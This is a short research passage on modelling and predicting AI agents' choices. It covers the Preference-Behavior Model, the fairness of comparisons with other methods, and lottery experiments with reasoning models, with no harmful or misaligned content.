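Re-running an agent shows how often it makes a choice but not why, so a company cannot learn from this alone whether better evidence or different instructions would change the choice. The company could try each remedy and run the agent again. A model can help the company choose which remedies to try and predict their results, which the new runs can then test.

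The most direct evidence on AI agents comes from the Preference-Behavior Model, which predicted choices in held-out scenarios better than four simpler models and transferred between games. The four did not include a flexible algorithm trained on the same choices, the agent's own forecasts, or predictions from a fixed number of new runs of the agent. A fair comparison would give each method the same resources and score them all on new wordings, new payoffs and decisions made in deployment. It would also test the mixed model without its heuristic component, to show how much that component contributes.

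Some AI models may need a mixture more than others. In the lottery experiments of Ge and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and other reasoning models came close to maximising expected payoff, so a heuristic could explain little more of their behaviour. The Preference-Behavior Model was tested on much smaller models, with 27 to 31 billion parameters. Neither experiment shows how well a mixed model would predict the largest AI models of late 2026, especially in long tasks where those models have to infer what other players know and want.
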